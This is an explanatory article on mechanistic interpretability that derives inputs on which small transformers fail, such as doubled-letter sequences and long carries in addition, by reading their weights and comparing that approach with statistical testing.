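# Finding the kinds of input on which a neural network fails by reading its weights

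## Why a low average can hide a class of failures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights are then fixed, and they determine everything the network computes. Developers usually evaluate the network by running it on new examples and averaging its errors. That average can be low even when the network does badly on a small class of inputs that a person could describe in a few words. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from medical imaging, in which leading skin-lesion classifiers did noticeably worse on darker skin, which was scarce in their training images.

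Most methods for finding such classes start from test results, but a smaller body of work in mechanistic interpretability starts from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the computation inside a trained network in terms a person can follow. Someone who understands how a network computes its answers can sometimes predict which inputs it will get wrong before running it on them.

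### Shares and losses

Loss is the error score for a single prediction. For a network that spreads probability over possible answers, the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network put on the right answer. A probability of 0.37 gives a loss of 1, and a probability of 0.0067 gives a loss of 5. The average loss is the expected value of that score over random inputs from some stated distribution, so it splits cleanly by group. A group, or subpopulation, is any class of inputs that a rule can pick out, such as sequences made of doubled letters. If the groups do not overlap and together cover every input, and group $g$ has share $p_g$ and average loss $L_g$, then

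$$L = \sum_g p_g L_g.$$

If a group makes up 1 input in 10,000 and has a loss of 5, while every other input has a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 5 = 1.0004. The group's higher loss raises the average by only 0.0004, which no ordinary test could detect. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 10,000 test inputs has a standard error of 0.01, which is 25 times larger than the increase. Training may never fix the failure for the same reason, because it follows the slope of the average loss, in which the group's own slope is multiplied by 0.0001.

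High loss does not always indicate a fault, though. When a phone number first appears in a text, even a perfect predictor, which knows the true probabilities but not the answer, has a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on each digit, because the digits are unguessable. A network with the same loss on those digits cannot do better. If the number appears again a paragraph later, the perfect predictor's loss falls to nearly zero once the repetition is under way, and a network whose loss is still 2.3 has failed to use the repetition. The sign of a defect is therefore the excess loss, which is the network's loss minus the perfect predictor's loss on the same inputs.

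An in-distribution failure is high loss on inputs that the training distribution can produce, however rarely. On inputs it cannot produce, the training data may not settle what the right answer is. For example, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many models to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree, such as ")(", so a model that follows the counting rule on those strings has made no mistake by the standard of its training.

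### What random tests miss

The chance that $n$ random inputs include no member of a group that makes up a fraction $p$ of inputs is $(1-p)^n$. For the group that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs misses it 90% of the time, and a test of 10,000 misses it 37% of the time. A test needs about 30,000 inputs to reduce that chance to 5%.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. After $n$ inputs, the limit at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early clinical trials, gives the exact solution, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For any sizeable $n$ this is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 inputs with no failures, the limit is therefore about 3 in 1,000.

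The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials, but $n$ then counts only the members of the subgroup. A large test can therefore miss a high failure rate in a rare class. A test of 30,000 inputs contains about three members of the 1-in-10,000 group. Even if the network handles all three correctly, the group's failure rate could be as high as 63% by the exact formula.

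Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to safety tests of language models. A clean result on a suite of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely for a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts as for one that misbehaves once in 2,000, so it hardly distinguishes the two. The same suite is large enough for common failures, since 299 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the rate is 1 in 100. The number of runs needed climbs steeply as failures get rarer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, notes that in general $n$ random inputs reveal almost nothing about behaviour much rarer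 than $1/n$, which is one motive for estimating such probabilities from a network's structure.

Even if the test set includes a few members of the class, they aren't labeled as such. Suppose 1% of ordinary inputs also have a loss of 5 or more. Among 30,000 test inputs, the three members of the rare class would then be mixed with about 300 unrelated high-loss inputs. Someone would have to suspect what the three have in common before they could pick them out.

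Language models do fail in this concentrated way. Kim and colleagues took school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into slots, and ran three small models on roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem, some of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI run at low reasoning effort, occurred when that fraction was 2/7. In one of them, the model calculated 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs concentrated the failures further, because voting filters out one-off slips and leaves the errors that recur. The researchers could see the pattern because they had built the slots and could tally failures slot by slot, which isn't possible with ordinary text.

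Much stronger models show a related gap between average and consistent performance. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families of four, each family made of one question and three close variants with, say, the names changed or the clauses reordered. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The estimated chance of answering a whole family correctly four times over, 16 right answers out of 16, averaged 85.8% for the same five. Further down the ranking the drop is larger: Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 91.2% to 63.0%. (Every question had defeated at least one model while the researchers were writing the test, so these are not failure rates for everyday use.)

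Some of that drop is just compounding, but the scores also show that errors are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. The questions that models fail are also hard to group by eye. Among the twelve best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on every try. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 in total. The researchers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic, so the variant must be hard for the models because of something other than the rule people used to sort the questions.

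### Searching for failing groups in data

The simplest remedy is to define subgroups by hand from recorded attributes, such as age, skin tone, weather or language, and compute the loss on each. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) object that such annotations are expensive and that this approach misses failures outside the recorded attributes. Automatic slice discovery aims to find failing subgroups without these annotations. Yu and colleagues use "error slice" to mean a subset of the data whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to make sense of them.

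Their own method searches a validation set, meaning labelled examples held back from training. It computes the network's loss on each example, uses a separate pretrained network to convert the examples into vectors, and links examples whose vectors lie close together. An optimiser then picks a subset of limited size with high loss and many links between its members. On a standard benchmark with known slices, between 47% and 61% of the method's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, depending on the kind of slice. That beat the three rival methods in the comparison, but many of the ten examples were still wrong, even though the data was known to contain a slice.

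Konforti and colleagues cluster misclassified validation examples by the human-readable concepts that a specially built network predicts before giving its answer, so each cluster comes with a description. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on newly written questions instead of a fixed test set. A language model with web search and a code interpreter writes questions with checkable answers, and a tree search steers it towards topics where the tested model has been failing. The system then clusters the failures, and a language model describes each cluster after comparing it with similar questions that the tested model got right.

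These methods all need examples of failure. A slice that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs has about five examples in a validation set of 50,000, which is very few to cluster. Adaptive search helps only after it has found a first failure. Kim and colleagues built a sampler that shifts towards slot values on which the model has failed, and it cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, but a round without any failure leaves the sampler unchanged. Reading the weights requires no failing examples, and it requires labelled data only for checking. It does require access to the weights and a network whose computation someone can follow, and the second requirement is severe for large models.

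### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites small transformers in a form that makes their weights readable, and much later work uses its terminology.

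The computation begins with the embedding, a matrix $W_E$ that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every later component reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. At the end the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$, converts the final vector into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

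$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Only the differences between logits matter, so raising one token's score lowers the probability of all the others.

The components that move information between positions are the attention heads. In the simplest case, one layer of heads and nothing else, the logits after the last token $x_n$ are a plain sum:

$$z = W_U W_E\, x_n + \sum_h \sum_{j \le n} A^h_{j}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, x_j.$$

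$x_j$ is the token at position $j$, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. The direct path, $W_U W_E x_n$, runs from the current token straight to the scores. It can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head $h$ adds a contribution from every position up to and including the current one, weighted by the attention $A^h_j$. These weights are positive and sum to 1 because they also come from a softmax, applied to the attention scores $x_n^{\top} W_E^{\top} W^h_{QK} W_E\, x_j$.

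So each head contains two separate tables. The QK matrix determines how strongly the head attends to each available token, given the current token. The OV matrix determines how an attended token affects the output scores.

Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle an oddity of tokenisation. The name Ralph with a space before it is one token, " Ralph". Without the space, for example just after an opening quotation mark, it splits into "R" and "alph". In a made-up example, the context has only two tokens, " Ralph" and then "R", and the only candidates for the third are "alph" and "obert". The direct path from "R" gives "obert" a score of 2 and "alph" a score of 0, so on its own it gives "alph" a probability of 12%. Suppose the model also has one head. Its QK matrix gives " Ralph" a score of 2.2 and "R" a score of 0, which the softmax turns into attention of 0.9 and 0.1. Its OV matrix maps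 " Ralph" to an increase of 5 in the score of "alph", and "R" to no change for either candidate. The head therefore adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the score of "alph". With "obert" still at 2, the probability of "alph" rises to 92%. If "alph" is right, the loss falls from 2.13 to 0.08.

Real transformers are more complicated, and most alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers because they had much less success in understanding them. With two or more attention layers, a head can also use the output of heads in earlier layers, and then its attention no longer reduces to a single table of token pairs.

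### From a mechanism to a failing input

To find failures from weights, researchers read a mechanism, derive inputs that it should get wrong, and measure the loss on those inputs. The head in the example raises "alph" after "R" whenever " Ralph" appears earlier in the text, whether or not Ralph is the person who comes next. It should therefore hurt predictions in texts that mention Ralph and then open a quotation with "Robert". With the numbers above, the loss on "obert" is 0.13 without the head and 2.58 with it. A name that has just appeared often does come back, so a perfect predictor would lean towards "alph" too, and whether the head's effect counts as a defect depends on the excess loss.

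*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* remarks that interpretability researchers rarely test their account of a model by predicting its outputs on new inputs. Such predictions can be wrong when the mechanism they are derived from explains only part of the model's behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers had identified as carrying out a task, on inputs where the full model makes mistakes. The hand-traced circuits, and most of the automatically extracted ones, often preserved the model's correct answers but failed to account for its errors.

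Measurement guards against this and against misreading single weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* analyzes a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, where each logit is the sum of a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The other paths push "utions" down so far that this weight affects the output about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token. Someone reading only the weights would miss this and predict a glaring error.

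## Doubled letters and forced word pairs in one- and two-layer transformers

Reading weights can also reveal errors that a network's design forces on it. Elhage and colleagues describe the contents of an attention head in a one-layer transformer as skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current token together change the score of a candidate next token. For example, one head raises the score of "alph" when " Ralph" appears earlier and "R" is the current token. Many other skip-trigrams come from ordinary phrases, since someone who writes "keep" may write "in mind" or "at bay" a few words later.

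### Forced word pairs

A head that learns both of those phrases also learns two that hardly anyone writes. Let $a$ be the earlier token, $b$ the current token and $c$ the candidate for the next one. The head's effect on the score of $c$ is roughly a product:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

Here $f_1$ is the attention from the current token to the earlier one, which depends on the QK matrix, and $f_2$ is the earlier token's effect on the candidate's score, which depends on the OV matrix. Neither factor depends on all three tokens. So if "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", the head also raises the score of "bay" after "keep ... in" and of "mind" after "keep ... at".

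Suppose "in" and "at" each attend to "keep" with weight 0.8, and "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 5. The head then adds 4 to the logits of both words after either preposition. It could avoid raising "bay" after "in" only if "in" didn't attend to "keep" or "keep" didn't raise "bay", but the first change would lose "keep in mind" and the second would lose "keep at bay". Two heads could handle one phrase each, but a model has far more phrases to learn than heads. Elhage and colleagues call these forced pairs "bugs" and often saw them in the heads of their one-layer models, although they think the factored form is probably worthwhile for the model overall.

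The harm a bug does depends on the rest of the model. Suppose there are only three candidates after "in", and the direct path gives "the" a score of 3, "mind" 0 and "bay" −3, because "in bay" is rare in any text. The head adds 4 to both "mind" and "bay", so the scores become 3, 4 and 1, and "mind" gets a probability of 71%. If the head had raised only "mind", that probability would be 73%, so the bug adds only 0.035 to the loss when "mind" is right. If the direct path had given "bay" a score of 0 as well, the same bug, with the same head weights, would have cut the probability of "mind" from 72% to 42% and added 0.54 to the loss.

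Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much these bugs increase the loss. They also left open whether the bugs persist in larger models, where they expected other components to partly mask them. They found their examples by searching for the largest entries in the heads' OV tables. Counting all the bugs would take a lot of work even in a one-layer model, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each head a table of 2.5 billion entries.

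### Competition for attention

A skip-trigram read correctly from the tables may still have no effect on a given input, because a head's attention weights sum to 1 and a token that draws more attention takes it away from the others. One-layer transformers are therefore more than collections of skip-trigrams. A made-up language shows this with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. T and F are equally likely given only the first letter or only the second.

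A sum of skip-trigrams gives each of A, B, C and D a fixed number of points towards T, with negative points favouring F. To get all four strings right, A + C and B + D must be positive, while A + D and B + C must be negative. But the two positive sums add up to A + B + C + D, and so do the two negative ones, and that total can't be both positive and negative.

Two competing heads can make the effect of C depend on whether A or B is also present. Suppose that from Q, the first head gives B an attention score of 10, C and D a score of 5, and A and Q itself a score of 0. Full attention to C raises T by 5, full attention to D raises F by 5, and the other letters have no effect. After ACQ, 99% of the attention goes to C, and T gains 4.9. After BCQ, B gets nearly all the attention, and T gains only 0.03. The second head is the same, but with A and B swapped and T and F swapped. The first head's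 OV table therefore links C to T while the second's links C to F, and a reader can't tell from either entry alone which link applies.

A real language model could use the same trick to turn a head off. For example, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles might attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing. Its skip-trigrams would then look valid in the weights but have no effect in code. An informal check of a trained one-layer model found that pairs and skip-trigrams described it only moderately well. Competition can also cause errors directly, for instance when many copies of a smaller number draw attention away from the largest number in a list.

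A member of the team behind the skip-trigram account accepted that the patterns compete, and compared them to proteins that can block each other from binding. In a separate comment, the same person pointed out that a bug exists only relative to a distribution of inputs. "Keep ... in bay" and "keep ... in mind" describe what the head does equally well, and only facts about English make the first a mistake. "Keep the boat in bay" might be ordinary in a harbour master's notes.

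Studying a model only on the inputs researchers care about can still mislead them. The same team member had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and had found a neat partial explanation. It failed on the full training data, because the components mostly did other things. A reading of the weights applies to every input, and researchers can then use the data distribution to determine which of the behaviours it reveals are common and which are wrong.

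### Weights that raise the loss

In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* made that link to the data for individual weights. The researchers took a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and output scores. They then measured how deleting a connection changed the average loss, and counted the connection as helpful if the loss rose and harmful if it fell. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful by this test, although its effect is tiny.

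Harmful connections were common but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had a positive estimate of helpfulness, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so had a negative estimate, though some estimates are too noisy to tell whether the connection helps or harms. The connections with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the strongest helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Deleting the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33.

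This is reassuring about average performance, but it doesn't answer the question that Elhage and colleagues left open, because helpfulness is itself an average. In the example above, deleting the link from "keep" to "bay" would reduce the loss by 0.035 each time "mind" follows "keep ... in". If the scores after "at" mirror those after "in", deleting it would also increase the loss by about 2.8 each time "bay" follows "keep ... at". The link therefore counts as helpful unless the first phrase is more than 80 times as common as the second. The bug arises when a useful attention pattern combines with a useful output effect, and a test that scores connections one at a time can rate both as helpful. To find out how much a bug increases the loss, someone has to identify the inputs it affects and measure the loss on those.

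### Four copies of a six-letter block

A hobbyist about two months into interpretability did this with much smaller transformers. The task was to predict 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block written four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The first block is unpredictable, but a perfect predictor gets every later letter right.

The later letters can be predicted by position or by matching letters. Position works because the next letter always matches the letter five places before the current one. An induction head matches letters by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer records at each position which letter came just before, and a head in the second layer searches those records for the current letter. Smeared keys make this possible in one layer. A key is the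 vector at each position that a head uses for comparison when computing where to attend, and smearing mixes each position's key with the previous position's key.

The researcher trained a one-layer model, a one-layer model with smeared keys, and a two-layer model. All three had four heads per layer, no MLP layers, and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. They used positional information only to compute attention, so the direct path depended only on the current letter. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 256 random sequences each, or 2.56 million sequences. That is less than 1% of the 309 million possible blocks, so a model could not succeed just by memorising them.

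The models learned to copy, but imprecisely. In the plain one-layer model, the heads copied from roughly the last ten letters and favoured the nearest ones. In the smeared-key model, two of the four heads copied the letter five places back. In all three models, the researcher also found mechanisms that lowered the scores of letters that had just appeared.

### Detecting suppression with eigenvalues

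The direct path in these models is a table of 26 by 26 numbers, which lists how each current letter changes the score of each possible next letter. A quick way to find out whether such a table mostly copies or mostly suppresses is to compute its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without otherwise turning it, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of letters that raises its own scores, and a negative one to a combination that lowers them. The researcher summarised them in a copying score:

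$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Eigenvalues of 3 and −1 give (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A random matrix should score near 0, since it tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Eigenvalues can also be complex, but in these models the imaginary parts were close to zero. Elhage and colleagues introduced the eigenvalue test for copying and found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer language model were significantly copying.

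The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which are the effects of each letter on its own score. A score near −1 therefore means that letters lower their own scores on average. It doesn't guarantee that every letter does. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still map some tokens to a lower score for themselves, because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another. The same problem arises with the signs reversed. In a two-letter alphabet, consider the table

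$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first column gives the effects of the first letter. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so its copying score is −1. Yet the first letter raises its own score by 1 and lowers the other letter's by 2, which makes a repeat more likely.

The score has other limitations. A table with −1 in every cell also scores −1, even though it lowers all the letters equally and so leaves the softmax output unchanged. Dividing every entry in a table by a thousand doesn't change its score. A score near −1 is therefore a good reason to suspect that a model avoids repeats, but it doesn't show how large the resulting loss will be.

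### Why the models suppress recent letters

The direct path scored very close to −1 in all three models. The researcher attributed this to the current letter having only a 1 in 26 chance of coming next. That can't be the whole reason, because every other letter has the same chance, given only the current letter.

Suppressing the current letter makes more sense as a correction to imprecise copying. A head that spreads its attention over the recent letters raises the scores of all the letters in the block, including the current one. After the first block, the letter five places back is certain to come next. The current letter and the four in between each match the next letter only about 4% of the time. Lowering the current letter's score removes an unlikely candidate whose score the copying heads have raised. A model whose heads attended precisely to the letter five places back would not need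 this correction.

Some attention heads also suppress recent letters. In the smeared-key model, the two heads that didn't copy attended to the previous few letters and had copying scores fairly close to −1. The researcher called them "anti-induction heads" because they find letters that are unlikely to come next and lower those letters' scores. Together, these heads and the direct path suppressed about the last three letters, including the current one. In the two-layer model, all the first-layer heads did something similar.

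The researcher guessed that such heads appear because there are so few candidates. Arithmetic supports this. Ruling out three of six equally likely letters lowers the loss from 1.79 to 1.10. Ruling out three of 50,000 equally likely tokens lowers it by only 0.00006, which would hardly justify using a head.

The work seems to be divided in a similar way between the heads of another small model. Adhikari (2025) trained attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of indirect object identification, a task in which a sentence mentions two people, repeats one, and should be completed with the other. A single layer with two heads reached perfect accuracy, and the heads specialised into an additive part and a contrastive part. Because there are only two names to choose from, ruling one out is enough to identify the other.

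### The loss on doubled letters

A model that suppresses the current letter should do badly when the right answer is to repeat it. The researcher analysed the weights and found a class of valid sequences that require such repeats. These sequences are built from blocks of three doubled letters, such as AABBCC. A full sequence of this kind has 24 letters, 12 of which are the same as the letter before them.

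As predicted, the loss rose, by 86% in the smeared-key model and by 65% in the two-layer model. The researcher reported that the plain one-layer model also had a much higher loss on such sequences, but published figures only for the other two. The table adds a calculation of the excess loss, which assumes that the reported averages cover 23 predictions per sequence, since nothing precedes the first letter. Five of those predictions fall in the first block, where even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 26 = 3.26 on each. The unavoidable loss is therefore 5 × 3.26 / 23 = 0.71 per prediction.

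| | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on random sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Loss on doubled-letter sequences | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Excess loss on random sequences (calculated) | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Excess loss on doubled-letter sequences (calculated) | 1.60 | 1.60 |

So the excess loss roughly triples in the smeared-key model and more than doubles in the two-layer model. A crude strategy would be to guess blindly in the first block and then guess evenly among the three letters seen so far. Its average loss on doubled-letter sequences would be 1.57, compared with 2.31. The trained models do considerably worse because they put their probability on the wrong letters.

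The repeats probably account for most of the extra loss. If the smeared-key model has the same average loss on the other 11 predictions as it does in random sequences, its average loss on the 12 repeats must be about 3.4, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among all 26 letters.

Only 1 in 17,576 six-letter blocks (26³ / 26⁶) consists of three doubled letters, if letters are drawn independently and the doubled letters may coincide (as in AAAABB). By this calculation, a test of 1,000 random sequences would contain no such blocks 94% of the time, and the 2.56 million training sequences would have contained about 146.

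The models failed even though their training data contained many repeated letters. About 18% of random blocks contain at least one adjacent pair of equal letters, so some 456,000 training sequences had a repeat inside the block. The suppression survived training because it usually improves predictions, which outweighs the loss it adds on repeats. If every repeat adds as much loss as the ones in doubled-letter sequences seem to, repeats after the first block account for only about 0.10 of the smeared-key model's average loss of 1.24. Doubled-letter sequences are rare, but each one incurs the added loss 12 times.

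This also means that ordinary testing could have found the failure. About 1 in 26 predictions calls for a repeat, so splitting the test loss by whether the next letter equals the current one would have shown the gap in a modest sample. Reading the weights gave a reason to try that split out of the many possible ones.

The evidence is thin. It comes from one person and a handful of tiny models, and the losses have no error bars. The comparison also doesn't control for the number of different letters. Doubled-letter blocks contain unusually few (at most three), which might raise the loss on its own. Testing blocks like ABCABC, which contain three letters but no adjacent repeats, would help to separate this explanation from suppression in the plain one-layer model, where the researcher found that only the direct path suppresses letters. In the smeared-key model, ABCABC should be hard too, because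 the right answer is among the three letters that the model suppresses. Deleting the direct path and measuring the loss again would test the mechanism more directly.

The result also does not carry over unchanged to language models. They too fail on some repetitive inputs, such as one word repeated many times, but through a different mechanism. In English, the direct path has to represent which words follow which, and a blanket rule against repeats helps much less when there are tens of thousands of candidates.

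### Similar test losses, different behaviour

The researcher made a second prediction, about inputs that the training distribution can't produce. The smeared-key model and the two-layer model had fairly similar losses on random sequences, but their attention patterns suggested that the smeared-key model copied mostly from the latest occurrence of the next letter, and the two-layer model mostly from the first. In training the two rules always give the same answer, because every block in a sequence is identical.

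They give different continuations if the second block differs from the first. After XYZRSTABCDEF, a model that copies from the first block should continue with XYZRSTXYZRST, and a model that copies from the latest block should continue with ABCDEFABCDEF. No training sequence begins this way, so neither continuation is correct, and the test compares the models' behavior instead of counting errors. The researcher ran both models on many such strings and measured the loss on the last 12 letters under each continuation.

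| Continuation after XYZRSTABCDEF | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Each model had the lower loss on the continuation the researcher expected it to predict. The difference was extreme for the two-layer model. Guessing uniformly among 26 letters gives a loss of 3.26, so a loss of 6.42 means the model was confidently predicting something else. The losses on random sequences gave no indication of a difference this large.

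The smeared-key model's preference is much weaker, and the model must be using the letters themselves as well as copying from a fixed distance. If it only copied the letter five places back, it would get the first six letters of XYZRSTXYZRST wrong. Even if it did no worse than a blind guess on those six and was perfect on the rest, its average loss would be 1.63, well above the measured 0.99. Smeared keys let the model use the second X to find the first and copy the Y that followed.

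The account of the two-layer model has the opposite gap, since it doesn't explain the model's high loss on ABCDEFABCDEF. The researcher thought that the second-layer heads found the first occurrence of the next letter by using the output of a first-layer head, which shifted information about letters from one position to another. But a model that relied on matching letters would do well on this sequence, because each letter in the continuation also appears earlier, followed by the same next letter. Only the first letter of the continuation would be hard to predict. The loss of 6.42 suggests that position strongly influences where the model attends, and that it attends to the start of the sequence even when the letters there don't match.

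So the attention patterns led to the right prediction, although the explanation based on them was incomplete. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports a similar result for its bracket classifiers. Models whose attention followed the nesting of the brackets on familiar strings were likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, even when ablation tests indicated that they did not rely on those attention patterns to carry out the rule.

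## Long carries in a transformer that adds numbers

Failures are easier to derive for addition, because the rules are fully known and anyone can work out which questions are hardest. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads and an MLP layer to add two five-digit numbers. The model reads a question such as 12345+67890= one digit at a time, then writes a six-digit answer, highest digit first. It saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions in training (an appendix says 1.5 million), so it couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

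People add from the right, because a carry in one column changes the column to its left. The model has to write the leftmost digit first. To answer 44444+55556 correctly, it must determine before writing anything that a carry from the units column will pass through every other column and make the first digit a 1.

### Three columns for each digit

Quirke and Barez split addition into subtasks. Base Add adds the two digits in a column and keeps the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 5 give 2. Make Carry 1 checks whether the two digits sum to at least 10, and Make Sum 9 checks whether they sum to exactly 9. Use Carry 1 adds a carry from the column to the right. Use Sum 9 handles a carry into a column whose digits sum to 9. The carry raises that sum to 10, which produces a carry into the next column to the left.

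Let $s_k$ be the sum of the two digits in column $k$, with the units as column 0. By Quirke and Barez's account, the model calculates the thousands digit, $A_3$, from three columns only:

$$A_3 = (s_3 + c) \bmod 10,$$

where $c$ is 1 if $s_2 \ge 10$, or if $s_2 = 9$ and $s_1 \ge 10$, and 0 otherwise. One head supplies the last digit of $s_3$. Another supplies whether $s_2$ is below 9, exactly 9 or above 9, and the remaining head supplies whether $s_1$ produces a carry. The MLP layer combines the three results. The hundreds digit follows the same rule one column further right, and the last two digits need only part of it.

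This rule gets 45+55 right. The units sum to 10, so the units digit is 0 and there is a carry. The tens sum to 9, and the carry makes the tens digit 0. The hundreds sum to 0, and the rule adds 1 because the tens sum to 9 and receive a carry from the units. The answer is 100, and the carry has passed through one column.

In 445+555 the carry has to pass through two.

| 445 + 555 | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
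|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two digits | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carry that really arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry according to the rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit according to the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the thousands digit, the rule covers only the hundreds and the tens, and both sum to 9. The carry starts in the units, which the rule doesn't cover, so the rule gives 0 instead of 1,000. Longer carries produce more wrong digits. For 4445+5555, the rule gives 9,000 instead of 10,000.

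Quirke and Barez found that loss was low on questions like 45+55 and high on questions like 445+555, as the rule implies. A second model, trained from a different random start and with a different optimiser, had the same weakness.

### How rare the failing questions are

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more. If questions are uniformly random, the chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next two is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. In a five-digit sum, such a carry can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds. No question can contain two of them, so the chance that a question contains one is 3 × 0.45%, or 1.35%.

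Quirke and Barez call these cascades "exceedingly rare", but their four examples all pass through three or four columns, which happens in only 0.09% of questions. The rule already fails at two columns, so the failing class is 15 times as large, and a random test of 1,000 questions would include 13 or 14 from it. Ordinary testing would find this failure much more easily than the one on doubled letters.

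The model also had many examples to learn from. Even 1.8 million uniform questions would have included about 24,000 of these carries, and the training data had more because Quirke and Barez changed their question generator to produce cascades more often. They report that 61% of the enriched data needed only Base Add, 33% needed a carry and 6% needed Use Sum 9. These figures fit shares of single digits much better than shares of whole questions, since only about 5% of uniform questions have no carry anywhere (0.55⁵). Counted over the five lower answer digits, uniform questions would give 61%, 36% and 3%, so on this reading the enrichment roughly doubled the share that needed Use Sum 9.

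### What supports the three-column rule

Quirke and Barez inferred the rule from the logic of addition, the model's attention patterns, ablations (experiments that disable part of a model) and training curves for each subtask, rather than reading it from the weight matrices. From the equals sign onwards, each head attends to one column at a time and moves one column to the right with every step. The heads are offset from each other by one step, so the model has data from three neighbouring columns at each step.

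Knocking out the attention at one step usually made one digit of the answer wrong. At the step that calculates $A_3$, 85 of the resulting wrong answers had only $A_3$ wrong, and no other pattern of errors occurred more than five times. This supports the claim that the model works out each digit separately.

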